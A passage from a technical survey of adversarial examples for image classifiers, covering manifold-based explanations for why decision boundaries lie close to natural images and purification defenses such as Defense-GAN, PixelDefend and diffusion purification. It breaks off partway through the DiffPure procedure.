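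This removes the advantage that normal directions have from being more numerous, and classifiers are slightly more vulnerable along the directions in which photographs vary most. That agrees with the comparison between tangent and random directions on MNIST and ImageNet. It is also consistent with the finding that unrestricted attacks are mostly off-manifold, since those attacks can use many more normal directions than tangent ones.

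However, the top 500 directions are only a loose substitute for the manifold. Most estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are far below 500, and a flat set that contains a curved manifold also contains many points off the manifold. A few directions account for most of the variation among photographs, so photographs vary only modestly along nearly all of the top 500. This may explain why the result is compatible with an earlier finding by Fawzi and colleagues that the directions to which two small networks are most sensitive contribute little to the difference between two photographs.

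Xiao and colleagues report that the top directions are also more dangerous for an adversarially trained network. But in their text, the network's accuracy is lower under the bottom 1,000 directions (58.74%) than under the top 1,000 (66.43%), which contradicts that conclusion. Either the order of the figures or the conclusion must be wrong, so this comparison is best left out.

### Splitting the adversarial risk

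So far the question has been which part of a given perturbation does the damage. One can also ask whether a classifier that resists purely tangent and purely normal changes is safe against mixtures of the two. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang and colleagues address this for two classes by defining four quantities:

- The standard risk R_std is the share of natural images that the classifier mislabels.
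- The adversarial risk R_adv(ε) is the share for which some point within distance ε has the wrong label.
- The normal risk R_nor(ε) counts only points that one reaches from the image by a perpendicular step of at most ε.
- The in-manifold risk R_in(ε) counts only points on the manifold within distance ε.

The adversarial risk can't be smaller than the normal or in-manifold risk for the same ε, because an unrestricted attacker can do everything a restricted one can. In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues prove that

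$$R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{nor}}(\varepsilon)+R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon)+R_{\text{near}}(\varepsilon).$$

The last term, the nearby-normal risk, is the share of images that are safe against both restricted attacks but have a vulnerable neighbour. That neighbour lies on the manifold within 2ε of the image, and a normal step of at most ε changes its label.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels an altered image x′ within ε of it. Let x″ be the point of the manifold nearest to x′. Since x is also on the manifold, x″ is no farther from x′ than x is, so x″ lies within 2ε of x. If the classifier mislabels x″, x is open to an in-manifold attack. If it labels x″ correctly, the step from x″ to x′ is a successful normal attack on x″, which is either x itself or a nearby point on the manifold. The argument requires a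 unique nearest point, so ε must be smaller than the manifold's reach.

The fourth term can be decisive. Suppose the data fill the segment from 0 to 1 on a horizontal line in the plane, all with the same label, and let ε = 0.1. The decision boundary runs at a distance of 1 above and below the line, except over 100 evenly spaced gaps of width 0.0001, where it comes within 0.05 of the line. The standard and in-manifold risks are zero, and only the points directly at a gap, 1% of the data, are vulnerable to a normal attack. But every point on the segment is within about 0.01 of a gap, so moving it slightly sideways and just over 0.05 upwards changes its label, which makes the adversarial risk 100%.

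With more and narrower gaps, the normal risk can be as close to zero as one likes while the adversarial risk stays at 100%. The abstract describes a case where the normal and in-manifold risks are both zero but the adversarial risk is not. The example doesn't show this, because its normal risk only approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the normal risk is exactly zero, the fourth term drops out and R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_in(2ε). This is because if a continuous classifier has one vulnerable point, the points around it are vulnerable too, and together they make the normal risk positive. So if the normal risk, the standard risk and the in-manifold risk at 2ε are all zero, the adversarial risk is zero too.

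The distances Shamir and colleagues measured suggest that the networks they tested don't depend on such gaps. Attacks restricted to directions normal to the manifold succeeded at almost the same distance as unrestricted attacks, so being able to move along the manifold as well helped the attacker very little. This again assumes that the autoencoder's estimate of these directions is roughly right.

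A journal version by the same group, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, uses an autoencoder to estimate the risks on real images. The sum of the first three terms exceeded the adversarial risk on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but not on MNIST. The group had no computable formula for the nearby-normal term. They suggest that this term may be large on MNIST, or that their searches missed the best normal and in-manifold perturbations. The inequality is a theorem, so the experiment tests the estimates rather than the inequality. The success on SVHN is only mildly encouraging, because the autoencoder's reconstructions were noticeably worse there.

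### Newer generative models

Diffusion models produce much more realistic images than the generative networks of 2018, so they should give better on-manifold attacks. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model toward images that a classifier mislabels. For 12 pairs of ImageNet classes, the adversarial images formed clusters between the true class and the target class in plots of image features. The paper compares these images to natural test errors, which are thought to arise when a classifier relies on context, such as a typical background, instead of the object. This is close to what Stutz and colleagues would predict. But an image halfway between two classes may no longer clearly belong to the true class, so the condition on the true label becomes harder to check.

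*GeoDetect* (2026) measures departures from a manifold directly, but in the space of CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts images before comparing them with text. For photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, adversarial embeddings had more of their squared length in directions where clean embeddings usually have little. This comparison with clean data is an advantage over measuring right angles alone. But an attack is designed to disturb the model's output, so an unusual embedding doesn't establish that the pixels have left the image manifold.

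## Why does the decision boundary pass so close to natural images?

An attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network typically moves a photograph by only about 0.30, or 1.4 grey levels per colour value. Photographs of different classes are much farther apart, so a boundary halfway between the classes would label them just as well and be far harder for an attack to reach. Normal directions dominate attacks mostly because there are so many of them, but that doesn't explain why the boundary is so close. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which make opposite predictions.

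### Linearity and tilting

In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model with weights w gives an image x the score w·x. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates. Because an image has thousands of coordinates, shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the score.

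Tanay and Griffin object that w·x is also a sum of n terms, so it grows along with the attacker's contribution. They trained one linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Enlarging the digits multiplies the distances between them by about 7, so the two changes look about equally strong. Dube raises the same objection in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018).

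The objection holds for enlarged digits because their neighbouring pixels carry the same information. If the coordinates varied independently, their contributions to w·x could partly cancel, so their sum would grow only as √n, while the attacker's effect would still grow as n. The linear argument may therefore hold for other high-dimensional data.

Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear classifier without adversarial examples. In its dataset, the left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. To cross its boundary, an attacker must turn the right half grey, and a person would also place the result between the two classes.

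Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts toward the data. Tilting, which is free in a direction without variance, costs very little where the variance is small. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with variance v_z in the low-variance direction and v in the direction that separates the classes. If the boundary's perpendicular turns toward the low-variance direction, from an angle θ₁ to θ₂, the share of the data that changes label is

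$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

With v = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, turning it from 9° to 81° relabels only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin argue that overfitting tilts the boundary during training. A classifier can correct its errors on a few odd training images by using directions that hardly matter for the rest. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, discourages this. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation led to a boundary midway between the class means and to the weakest adversarial examples, while weak regularisation led to strong ones. These results may not carry over to deep networks, since Tanay and Griffin stress that attacks on linear digit classifiers are plainly visible, unlike attacks on deep networks.

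### Weights that training leaves alone

Two later groups looked for a similar mechanism in settings closer to real networks. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and Haldar, Xing and Song studied the gap between the ambient and the intrinsic dimension. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) summarises both results as showing that adversarial perturbations can be arbitrarily small when there are enough redundant dimensions, such as useless background pixels.

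A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let the network be

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

and let all training images lie in a d-dimensional subspace through the origin. Each step of gradient descent changes w_j by a weighted sum of training images, and such a sum also lies in the subspace. The part of w_j normal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value. It has no effect on any training image, so the loss gives no reason to change it. Away from the subspace, however, these leftover parts give f a slope. If the initial weights are independent with variance s², the expected squared length of that slope is

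$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_{\perp}f(x)\rVert^2=s^2\,(n-d)\sum_{j\ \text{active at}\ x}a_j^2 .$$

For a fixed s, the slope grows as the square root of the codimension, and the distance to the boundary shrinks accordingly. Many networks instead start with s² near 1/n, so the slope barely depends on n. But photographs lie farther apart at higher resolution, so the boundary still gets closer relative to the distances between them.

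On this account, the boundary passes close to the data because training fails to remove a random tilt, not because anything pulls the boundary there. Smaller initial weights would reduce the tilt, as would weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

This explanation has two problems when applied to photographs. First, Haldar and colleagues point to studies in which removing low-variance directions from the data did not make networks more robust. Second, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* notes that perturbations made for one network often fool another. Leftover slopes in two separately initialised networks would be nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 on CIFAR-10, so an attack on one would hardly affect the other. Random leftover slopes may contribute to the boundary's closeness to natural images, but they can't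 explain attacks that transfer.

### Codimension and the gaps between samples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask whether adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images, is enough to move the boundary away. This training supplies labels only inside balls of radius ε around the training images. A robust classifier must correctly label a whole tube around the manifold, and in high codimension the balls cover almost none of the tube's volume.

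The effect appears even for a line segment in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. If samples are spaced ε apart along the segment, the balls of radius ε around them cover it twice over, but they fill less than 5% of the tube of radius ε around it. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and a ball reaches that surface only directly beside its centre.

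For N samples on a d-dimensional manifold M, with ε no larger than the reach, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac n2+1\right)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^{d}N}{\mathrm{vol}(M)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Take a flat 20-dimensional piece in the same space, with samples on a grid just dense enough that every point of the piece is within ε of one. The balls then fill at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube. The number of samples needed to cover the piece itself doesn't depend on n, but the number needed to cover the tube grows at least as (n − d)^(d/2).

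This allows errors near the manifold but doesn't imply that there are any. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. Let ρ be the smallest distance from the data to the ideal boundary, and let every point of the manifold be within δ of a sample. Nearest neighbour correctly labels the whole tube of radius ε around the manifold if δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε). A method that is reliable only in balls of radius ρ around the samples has that guarantee if δ ≤ ρ − ε. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension d, the ball method therefore needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many samples, or at least 1,024 times as many for d = 20.

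Nearest neighbour does better because a step perpendicular to a flat piece of the manifold doesn't change which sample is closest. High codimension therefore harms only classifiers that extrapolate badly in normal directions. Neural networks are also less limited than the ball method, since robust CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks on many test photographs far outside the balls around their training images.

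### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe how training could bring the boundary close to natural images. The image manifold can be thought of as a horizontal sheet in a cube, with cat and guacamole pictures scattered over it. They think the boundary is another nearly horizontal sheet, rather than the vertical wall one might expect, winding between the two kinds of picture.

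A random initial boundary passes above the manifold in some places and below it in others. Where it passes above, cats and guacamoles are on the same side, so the network mislabels one or the other. Training pushes the boundary down at the mislabelled pictures and doesn't move it at the others. Where the boundary passes below, training pushes it up. Nearly all the pushes are toward the manifold, so the boundary soon lies close to it. In a slower second phase, training bends the boundary into shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamoles.

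If the network's confidence changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough, and an attacker can cross the boundary with a tiny step. Because that step is vertical rather than toward images of guacamole, it adds nothing that looks like guacamole. A typical unit vector in such a direction has entries of about 1/√n, which look like faint static. The attack also contributes to the noisy look. Shamir and colleagues point out that L-infinity attacks make even negligible changes as large as important ones, whereas L2 perturbations tend to follow the outline of the object.

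According to the model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. If each altered image lies 2ε from its original, the dimples must become about 2ε deeper. Deeper dimples take longer to learn, and the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images, so accuracy may fall. The shortest way out of a deep dimple is partly sideways, along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why the perturbations that fool robust networks begin to resemble the target class.

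They observed both phases directly in small networks, with data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from the test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. This distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated without falling further.

This curve is weak evidence for clinging. The distance was quite small at the start, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to the high dimension. If a random boundary is already near every photograph, clinging explains only the further decrease in distance. The curve also doesn't measure the boundary's shape. A tilting boundary, or any network whose scores become more sensitive during training, could produce the same curve.

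### Concentration of measure

A random boundary can start out close because high-dimensional spaces often have concentration of measure, which means almost every point is near any set that isn't extremely small. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this effect with two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They proved a bound on the average distance to the nearest error that depends on the error rate and holds for every model. The networks they trained came close to this bound.

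On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the sphere starts about 0.10 from the equator, so half of all points lie within about 0.10 of the cap. Two random points, by comparison, are typically 1.41 apart. Of all sets that cover 1% of the sphere, a cap has the fewest points near it, so if the errors cover 1% in any other shape, at least half of all points are still within about 0.10 of an error. Reducing the error rate a thousandfold increases this distance only to about 0.19.

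These errors lie on the data manifold, so the explanation doesn't rely on directions normal to the manifold. But the explanation weakens as the intrinsic dimension falls. On a 20-dimensional sphere, the distance for a 1% error rate is about 0.5. If photographs have only a few tens of dimensions, concentration along the manifold is too weak to explain invisible attacks.

Other theorems apply to the whole of image space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, examine one by Shafahi and colleagues. Suppose a label region fills less than half of the cube, and the images of that class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform noise. The share of them that the classifier mislabels, or that have an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, is then at least

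$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. But U is at least 1/v for a class that fills only a fraction v of the cube, and no finite U exists for a class that lies exactly on a low-dimensional manifold.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated v for real pictures by fitting a box of volume e^(−λn) around each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Even with λ = 0.80, the theorem doesn't apply to attacks whose mean squared change per colour value is below about 0.25, which corresponds to half the full brightness range. Real attacks typically need between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The volume estimates are rough, because most of the pictures were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals. But the gap is so wide that better estimates would be unlikely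 to make the theorem apply to real attacks.

Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same pictures at each of four sizes. They then measured the squared change per colour value that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on photographs of food and on AI-generated pictures, which it had to label by generator. The last two columns convert the change to total L2 length.

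| Task and training | Squared change, 64 × 64 | Squared change, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ordinary | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, adversarial | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Generators, ordinary | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Generators, adversarial | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 0.32 |

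The change per colour value falls in every row, but the total length rises for food. This conflicts with a theorem by Dube, under which the expected L2 length should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. His proof compares a label region to a ball of radius R, where a random point is on average only R/(n + 1) from the surface. But a random point in a label region is noise, and photographs are far too rare there to affect the average.

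Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design causes the trend. One of their models, based on CLIP, first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives its core network a fixed number of inputs. Attacks on this model also became easier, so the number of inputs can't be the whole cause. Larger pictures also contain finer detail and let an attacker add finer detail.

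### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Haldar and colleagues attribute the boundary's closeness to unfinished training. They call directions in which the data varies a lot on-manifold and those in which it varies little off-manifold. In their example, a network learns to tell birds from insects. Wing length is on-manifold and separates most of the animals, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak is off-manifold and separates all of them. If training stops when the network uses wing length well but beaks only slightly, it can label every animal correctly and still have a boundary very close to some of them.

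Gradient descent learns low-variance directions slowly because it uses the same step size in every direction, and that step must be small enough for the high-variance directions, where the loss curves most. For linear models and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues show that the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions grows as (σ_on/σ_off)², where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. If σ_on is 100 times σ_off, the low-variance directions take on the order of 10,000 times as many steps. Meanwhile, the loss can look almost fully minimised, because learning the high-variance directions alone reduces it to a level set by how much the classes overlap in those directions.

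Even under this explanation, most images should be safe from attack. Suppose birds have x₂ = 1 and x₁ between −1 and 9, and insects have x₂ = −1 and x₁ between −9 and 1. The boundary x₁ + 1.1x₂ = 0 labels all of them correctly. The nearest birds are only 0.07 from this boundary, whereas they would be 1 from the best boundary. But if the birds are evenly spread, only 14% of them are closer than 1 to this boundary. Attacks on ordinary networks succeed on nearly every photograph. For this explanation to account for that, the classes would have to overlap almost everywhere in the high-variance directions.

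The experiments are striking if they hold up. Haldar and colleagues trained networks on unaltered images for up to 1,000 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 4,000 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy soon stopped changing, but robust accuracy kept rising. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 60% for perturbations of size 8/255, compared with the 47.04% that Haldar and colleagues cite for a network trained on adversarial examples. On the two smaller datasets, it rose faster with an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss. Networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling of each layer's outputs, showed no gain in robust accuracy.

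These figures come from PGD. After thousands of epochs the loss is almost zero, and the gradient that PGD follows can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero and PGD stops changing the image. An attack on the raw class scores would avoid this problem. Until someone confirms the figures with such an attack, they are better treated as a possible failure of PGD than as evidence of robustness.

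### Perturbations as predictive features

Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an attacker's perturbations change patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict a photograph's label. A network trained for accuracy uses these "non-robust features".

Their best-known experiment tests this with wrong labels. Shamir and colleagues retell it for two classes:

1. Train a network on photographs of cats and guacamoles.
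2. Alter each training photograph slightly so that this network gives it the other label.
3. Train a new network on the altered photographs only, with the other label attached to each.

In the new training set, every image that looks like a cat to a person is labeled "guacamole", and vice versa. Yet the second network labels a significant fraction of ordinary cat photographs as cats. If the perturbations were meaningless, it should have learned the swapped labels.

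In the dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary runs ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat 2ε down and each guacamole 2ε up. The second network's boundary stays close to these shifted images and passes ε above the lowered cats, which are now labeled guacamole. It therefore runs ε below the original cats, as the first boundary did, and by the same argument ε above the original guacamoles.

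This reading assumes that the second network relies on a tiny vertical shift rather than the large visible difference between cats and guacamoles, which not every classifier would do. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary in the plane, x₁ + 10x₂ = 0, the attack moves (1, 0) to about (0.98, −0.20) and (−1, 0) to about (−0.98, 0.20). After the labels are swapped, the straight boundary with the widest margin between these two new points mislabels both original points. The second network's success therefore needs a separate explanation, either the clinging phase or features that are easy for networks to use.

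The result is also hard to reconcile with Haldar and colleagues' claim that networks learn high-variance directions first. If so, the second network should first learn the visible content, which predicts the wrong label.

The features view explains transfer more easily than its rivals, because separate networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same patterns. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model. They regard their model and the features view as complementary, with non-robust features corresponding to off-manifold directions. This works only if natural images lie approximately on the manifold. If they lay exactly on a flat manifold, they wouldn't vary in the directions normal to it, so nothing in those directions could help predict a label.

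### Predictions that would separate the accounts

One test would be to train a classifier on natural images reduced to their components in the low-variance directions that attacks use. The features view and the slow-learning account both predict that this classifier will do clearly better than chance on new images. If it doesn't, the perturbations use directions that carry no information, as in the calculation with leftover weights.

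Longer training with little regularisation should make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples if overfitting tilts the boundary, and less vulnerable if slow learning is the cause. The results of Haldar and colleagues support the slow-learning explanation, but only if they also hold under a stronger attack.

Varying image resolution could separate the effect of codimension from that of features. Enlarging a picture by interpolation raises the codimension without adding detail. If codimension matters by itself, fooling a network should then take a smaller change to each colour value, but the features view gives no reason to expect this. Tanay and Griffin found no such decrease when they enlarged images of digits, though they tested only linear classifiers. The 2026 experiments can't settle the question because their larger pictures also contained more detail.

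The accounts also differ on what adversarial training changes. Under the dimpled manifold model, the boundary stays much the same, and a slightly longer step in the old off-manifold direction still crosses it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures instead that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. If so, even a much longer step in the old direction might not cross it. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the network learns to rely on different features. All three accounts can explain why adversarial perturbations for robust networks look more like the target class, so that observation doesn't help choose between them.

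If adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, it should also make the boundary bend more sharply. Paiton and colleagues instead found that the boundary was flatter in adversarially trained networks. But they measured curvature at the boundary points closest to the images, so they could have missed sharp bends farther up the sides of a dimple.

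## How can an input be moved back toward the manifold?

Exact projection would protect a classifier whichever of these accounts is right, because the classifier would receive only natural images and its mistakes elsewhere would do no harm. Real purifiers only approximate projection, and their errors can leave an image in the region near the decision boundary.

### What exact projection guarantees

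Let x be a natural image on the manifold M, let x′ = x + δ be the attacked version, and let p be the point of M nearest to x′. The bound used earlier to split the adversarial risk applies here too, because p is no farther from x′ than x is:

$$\lVert p-x\rVert\;\le\;\lVert p-x'\rVert+\lVert x'-x\rVert\;\le\;2\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

If the victim model gives x's label to every manifold point within 2‖δ‖ of x, it also gives that label to p. This condition applies only to manifold points, so the model can be arbitrarily fragile off the manifold. The nearest point doesn't have to be unique, because the bound holds for every nearest point.

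The factor of 2 is necessary in the worst case. If M is a circle of radius 1 and the attacker moves x to the centre, all points of the circle are equally near, so p could be the point opposite x, at a distance of 2 from x. On a flat manifold, projection removes the normal part of δ and keeps the tangent part, so p is at most ‖δ‖ from x. For a random perturbation and a flat 20-dimensional manifold in the space of CIFAR-10 images, p would typically be 8% of ‖δ‖ from x.

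The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so the condition covers natural images within 3.48 of the original, or about 16 grey levels per colour value. Two natural images that similar will nearly always show the same thing, but it is less certain that the model labels all such images correctly. Projection does not defend against the on-manifold adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues found.

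### The error of a learned purifier

A learned purifier returns a point that is some distance η from the manifold M. The guarantee then holds only if the model is also correct at every point within η of the relevant part of M. The model must therefore already resist perturbations of size η, but the purifier was added because the model doesn't resist small perturbations.

The earlier example in the plane, with data on the line x₂ = 0 and f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂, shows how badly this can go. Suppose a purifier has learned the slightly tilted line x₂ = −s·x₁ and projects exactly onto that. It moves the clean point (x₁, 0) to

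$$\frac{x_1}{1+s^2}\,(1,\,-s),\qquad\text{where}\qquad f=\frac{1-10s}{1+s^2}\;x_1 .$$

When s = 0.05, f is about 0.5x₁ and every clean point is still classified correctly. When s is above 0.1, f has the wrong sign for every data point, so the purifier reduces accuracy on clean data from 100% to zero. A slope of 0.1 is a tilt of 5.7 degrees. A tilt in the other direction would cause no errors, because it moves the points away from the boundary.

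A small error in the worst direction can change the label a classifier gives a photograph. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used had reconstruction errors larger than the 0.30 that a typical attack needs. Yet errors of this size needn't ruin accuracy on clean images. In a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, an error in a random direction typically changes the score only 1/55 as much as an equally long error along the gradient. A random error would have to be about 17 long to change the score as much as an attack of 0.30.

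But a purifier's error depends on the input, which the attacker chooses, so the error isn't random. If the learned curve in the plane follows the data line closely except for a few narrow dips, the dips act like the narrow gaps in the earlier example of nearby-normal risk. They lower clean accuracy only slightly, but an attacker can nudge many more images sideways into them.

### Reconstruction and latent search

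*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains an autoencoder on clean images only and uses it as a detector and as a "reformer". One kind of detector rejects an input if it differs from the autoencoder's copy by more than a threshold. Another compares the victim model's class probabilities for the input with those for the copy. If the input passes, the reformer replaces it with an autoencoder's copy. Screening inputs first is sensible because projection is only trustworthy for inputs close to the manifold.

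According to Meng and Chen, an ideal reformer shouldn't change the label of a normal image and should bring an adversarial image close to normal ones. Training directly rewards only the first property. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three small convolutional layers and no bottleneck, the narrow middle layer that forces an autoencoder to compress. Without a bottleneck, the network would get a perfect training score if it copied its input exactly, including any perturbation. Anything this network removes is lost because the network is too simple to copy its input well. Meng and Chen report that MagNet fails against an attacker who knows its parameters.

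Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, come closer to projection in the geometric sense. They replace the manifold with the possible outputs G(z) of a GAN's generator G, where z is a list of random numbers. Purification then has three steps:

1. Start from R random choices of z.
2. From each, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x′‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
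3. Give the classifier the generated image with the smallest distance.

This can fail even on clean images, because the search may stop at a poor local minimum or the generator may not be able to produce anything close to the input. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the second problem disappears if the GAN has enough capacity and training makes its distribution match that of the data. Neither condition can be verified for photographs.

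They also train some classifiers on the generator's reconstructions instead of the original images. These classifiers learn labels at the points where the purifier will put their inputs, which directly addresses the purifier's error. In the plane, a classifier trained on the tilted line would label that line correctly at any tilt. On their two datasets of small grey images, both kinds of classifier performed almost equally well against attacks made without access to the model. This suggests the reconstructions of these simple images were close enough to the originals.

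Another problem is that the generator's outputs form a connected set, because the lists z fill a connected space and G is continuous. If cat and truck images lie on separate manifolds, a generator that produces both must also produce images that are neither, and the search may end at one of these. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) examines whether these generators need to account for the manifold's topology.

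The same search can use a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into a picture in a single step. Its pictures are much better than those of early GANs, so the reconstruction error should be smaller. However, the noise has as many coordinates as the picture, so the model's outputs don't automatically form a low-dimensional set. The search therefore also has to keep the noise typical, or it could find an unusual noise input that reproduces the perturbation along with the photograph.

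### Projection and density

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) searches for the most probable image within an L-infinity distance ε_defend of the input, rather than the nearest natural image. It computes an image's probability with PixelCNN, a network that goes through the image row by row and predicts probabilities for each colour value from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the probability of the whole image.

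An exact search isn't feasible, so PixelDefend works greedily. For each colour value in turn, it considers the values within ε_defend of the current one and picks the most probable given those it has already settled. This takes 3,072 predictions for a CIFAR-10 image and may not find the most probable image overall. If ε_defend is too small, the perturbation remains, and if it is too large, the picture's meaning may change. Song and colleagues set it somewhat above the attacker's limit. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried, but the attackers in this comparison knew about the classifier and not about PixelDefend.

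Projection leaves every natural image in place, however rare, but moving toward higher density (density ascent) shifts a rare one along the manifold toward more common ones. Suppose the images on the data line cluster in two bell curves of standard deviation 0.5, centred at −1 and 1, with the left cluster nine times as common. The classes meet at 0, but the density between the two peaks is lowest at about x₁ = 0.37. Without a limit on distance, density ascent would therefore move every natural image between 0 and 0.37 to the left peak, in the wrong class.

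Density ascent can correct changes that projection can't, because it brings nearby inputs to the same peak and so also undoes small moves along the manifold. But a peak of the density can be a very unusual image. In a 20-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, for example, the peak is at the mean, while samples are typically about 4.5 away from it. Purifiers that use density ascent therefore need to stop before they reach the peak.

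### Tweedie's formula

Strictly speaking, images that lie exactly on a thin manifold have no density in image space. Adding noise solves this. Let X be a random natural image with distribution P, and let Y = X + σΞ, where Ξ is normal noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. Y has a smooth density p_σ everywhere, which is an average of bell curves φ_σ centred on the natural images. The gradient of its logarithm is called the score. Differentiating each bell curve gives

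$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{\int\frac{x-y}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x)\,dP(x)}{\int\varphi_\sigma(y-x)\,dP(x)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=y]-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The last step holds because the bell curves weight each natural image x by how likely it is to have produced y. Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=y]=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y).$$

The left-hand side is the average of all natural images that could have produced the noisy image y, and it is also the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. A network trained to remove noise therefore learns the score without computing a density, and its correction to a noisy image points toward higher probability density.

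In the plane, the formula combines projection with density ascent. If the data on the line are normally distributed with variance v around the origin, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=y]=\left(\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,y_1,\;0\right).$$

Like projection, the ideal denoiser removes the whole normal part for any σ. It also moves the point along the line toward the centre of the data, by about 8% of its distance from the centre for v = 1 and σ = 0.3. The attacked point (0.99, −0.11) moves to about (0.91, 0), where the classifier labels it correctly.

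A single step works less well on a curved manifold because the average of several plausible images usually lies off the manifold, and it gets blurrier as σ increases. Diffusion models avoid this by removing the noise in many small steps.

### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model that someone has already trained on clean images. Such a model describes a process that gradually turns an image into pure noise as time t runs from 0 to 1, at a rate β(t). DiffPure stops partway, at a chosen time t*, and comes back:

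1. Jump directly to the noisy image at time t*, using α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(u) du) and fresh noise ε from a standard normal distribution:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon .$$

2. Return to t = 0 in small steps of length h. Each step uses the score s that the network has learned and some new noise z:

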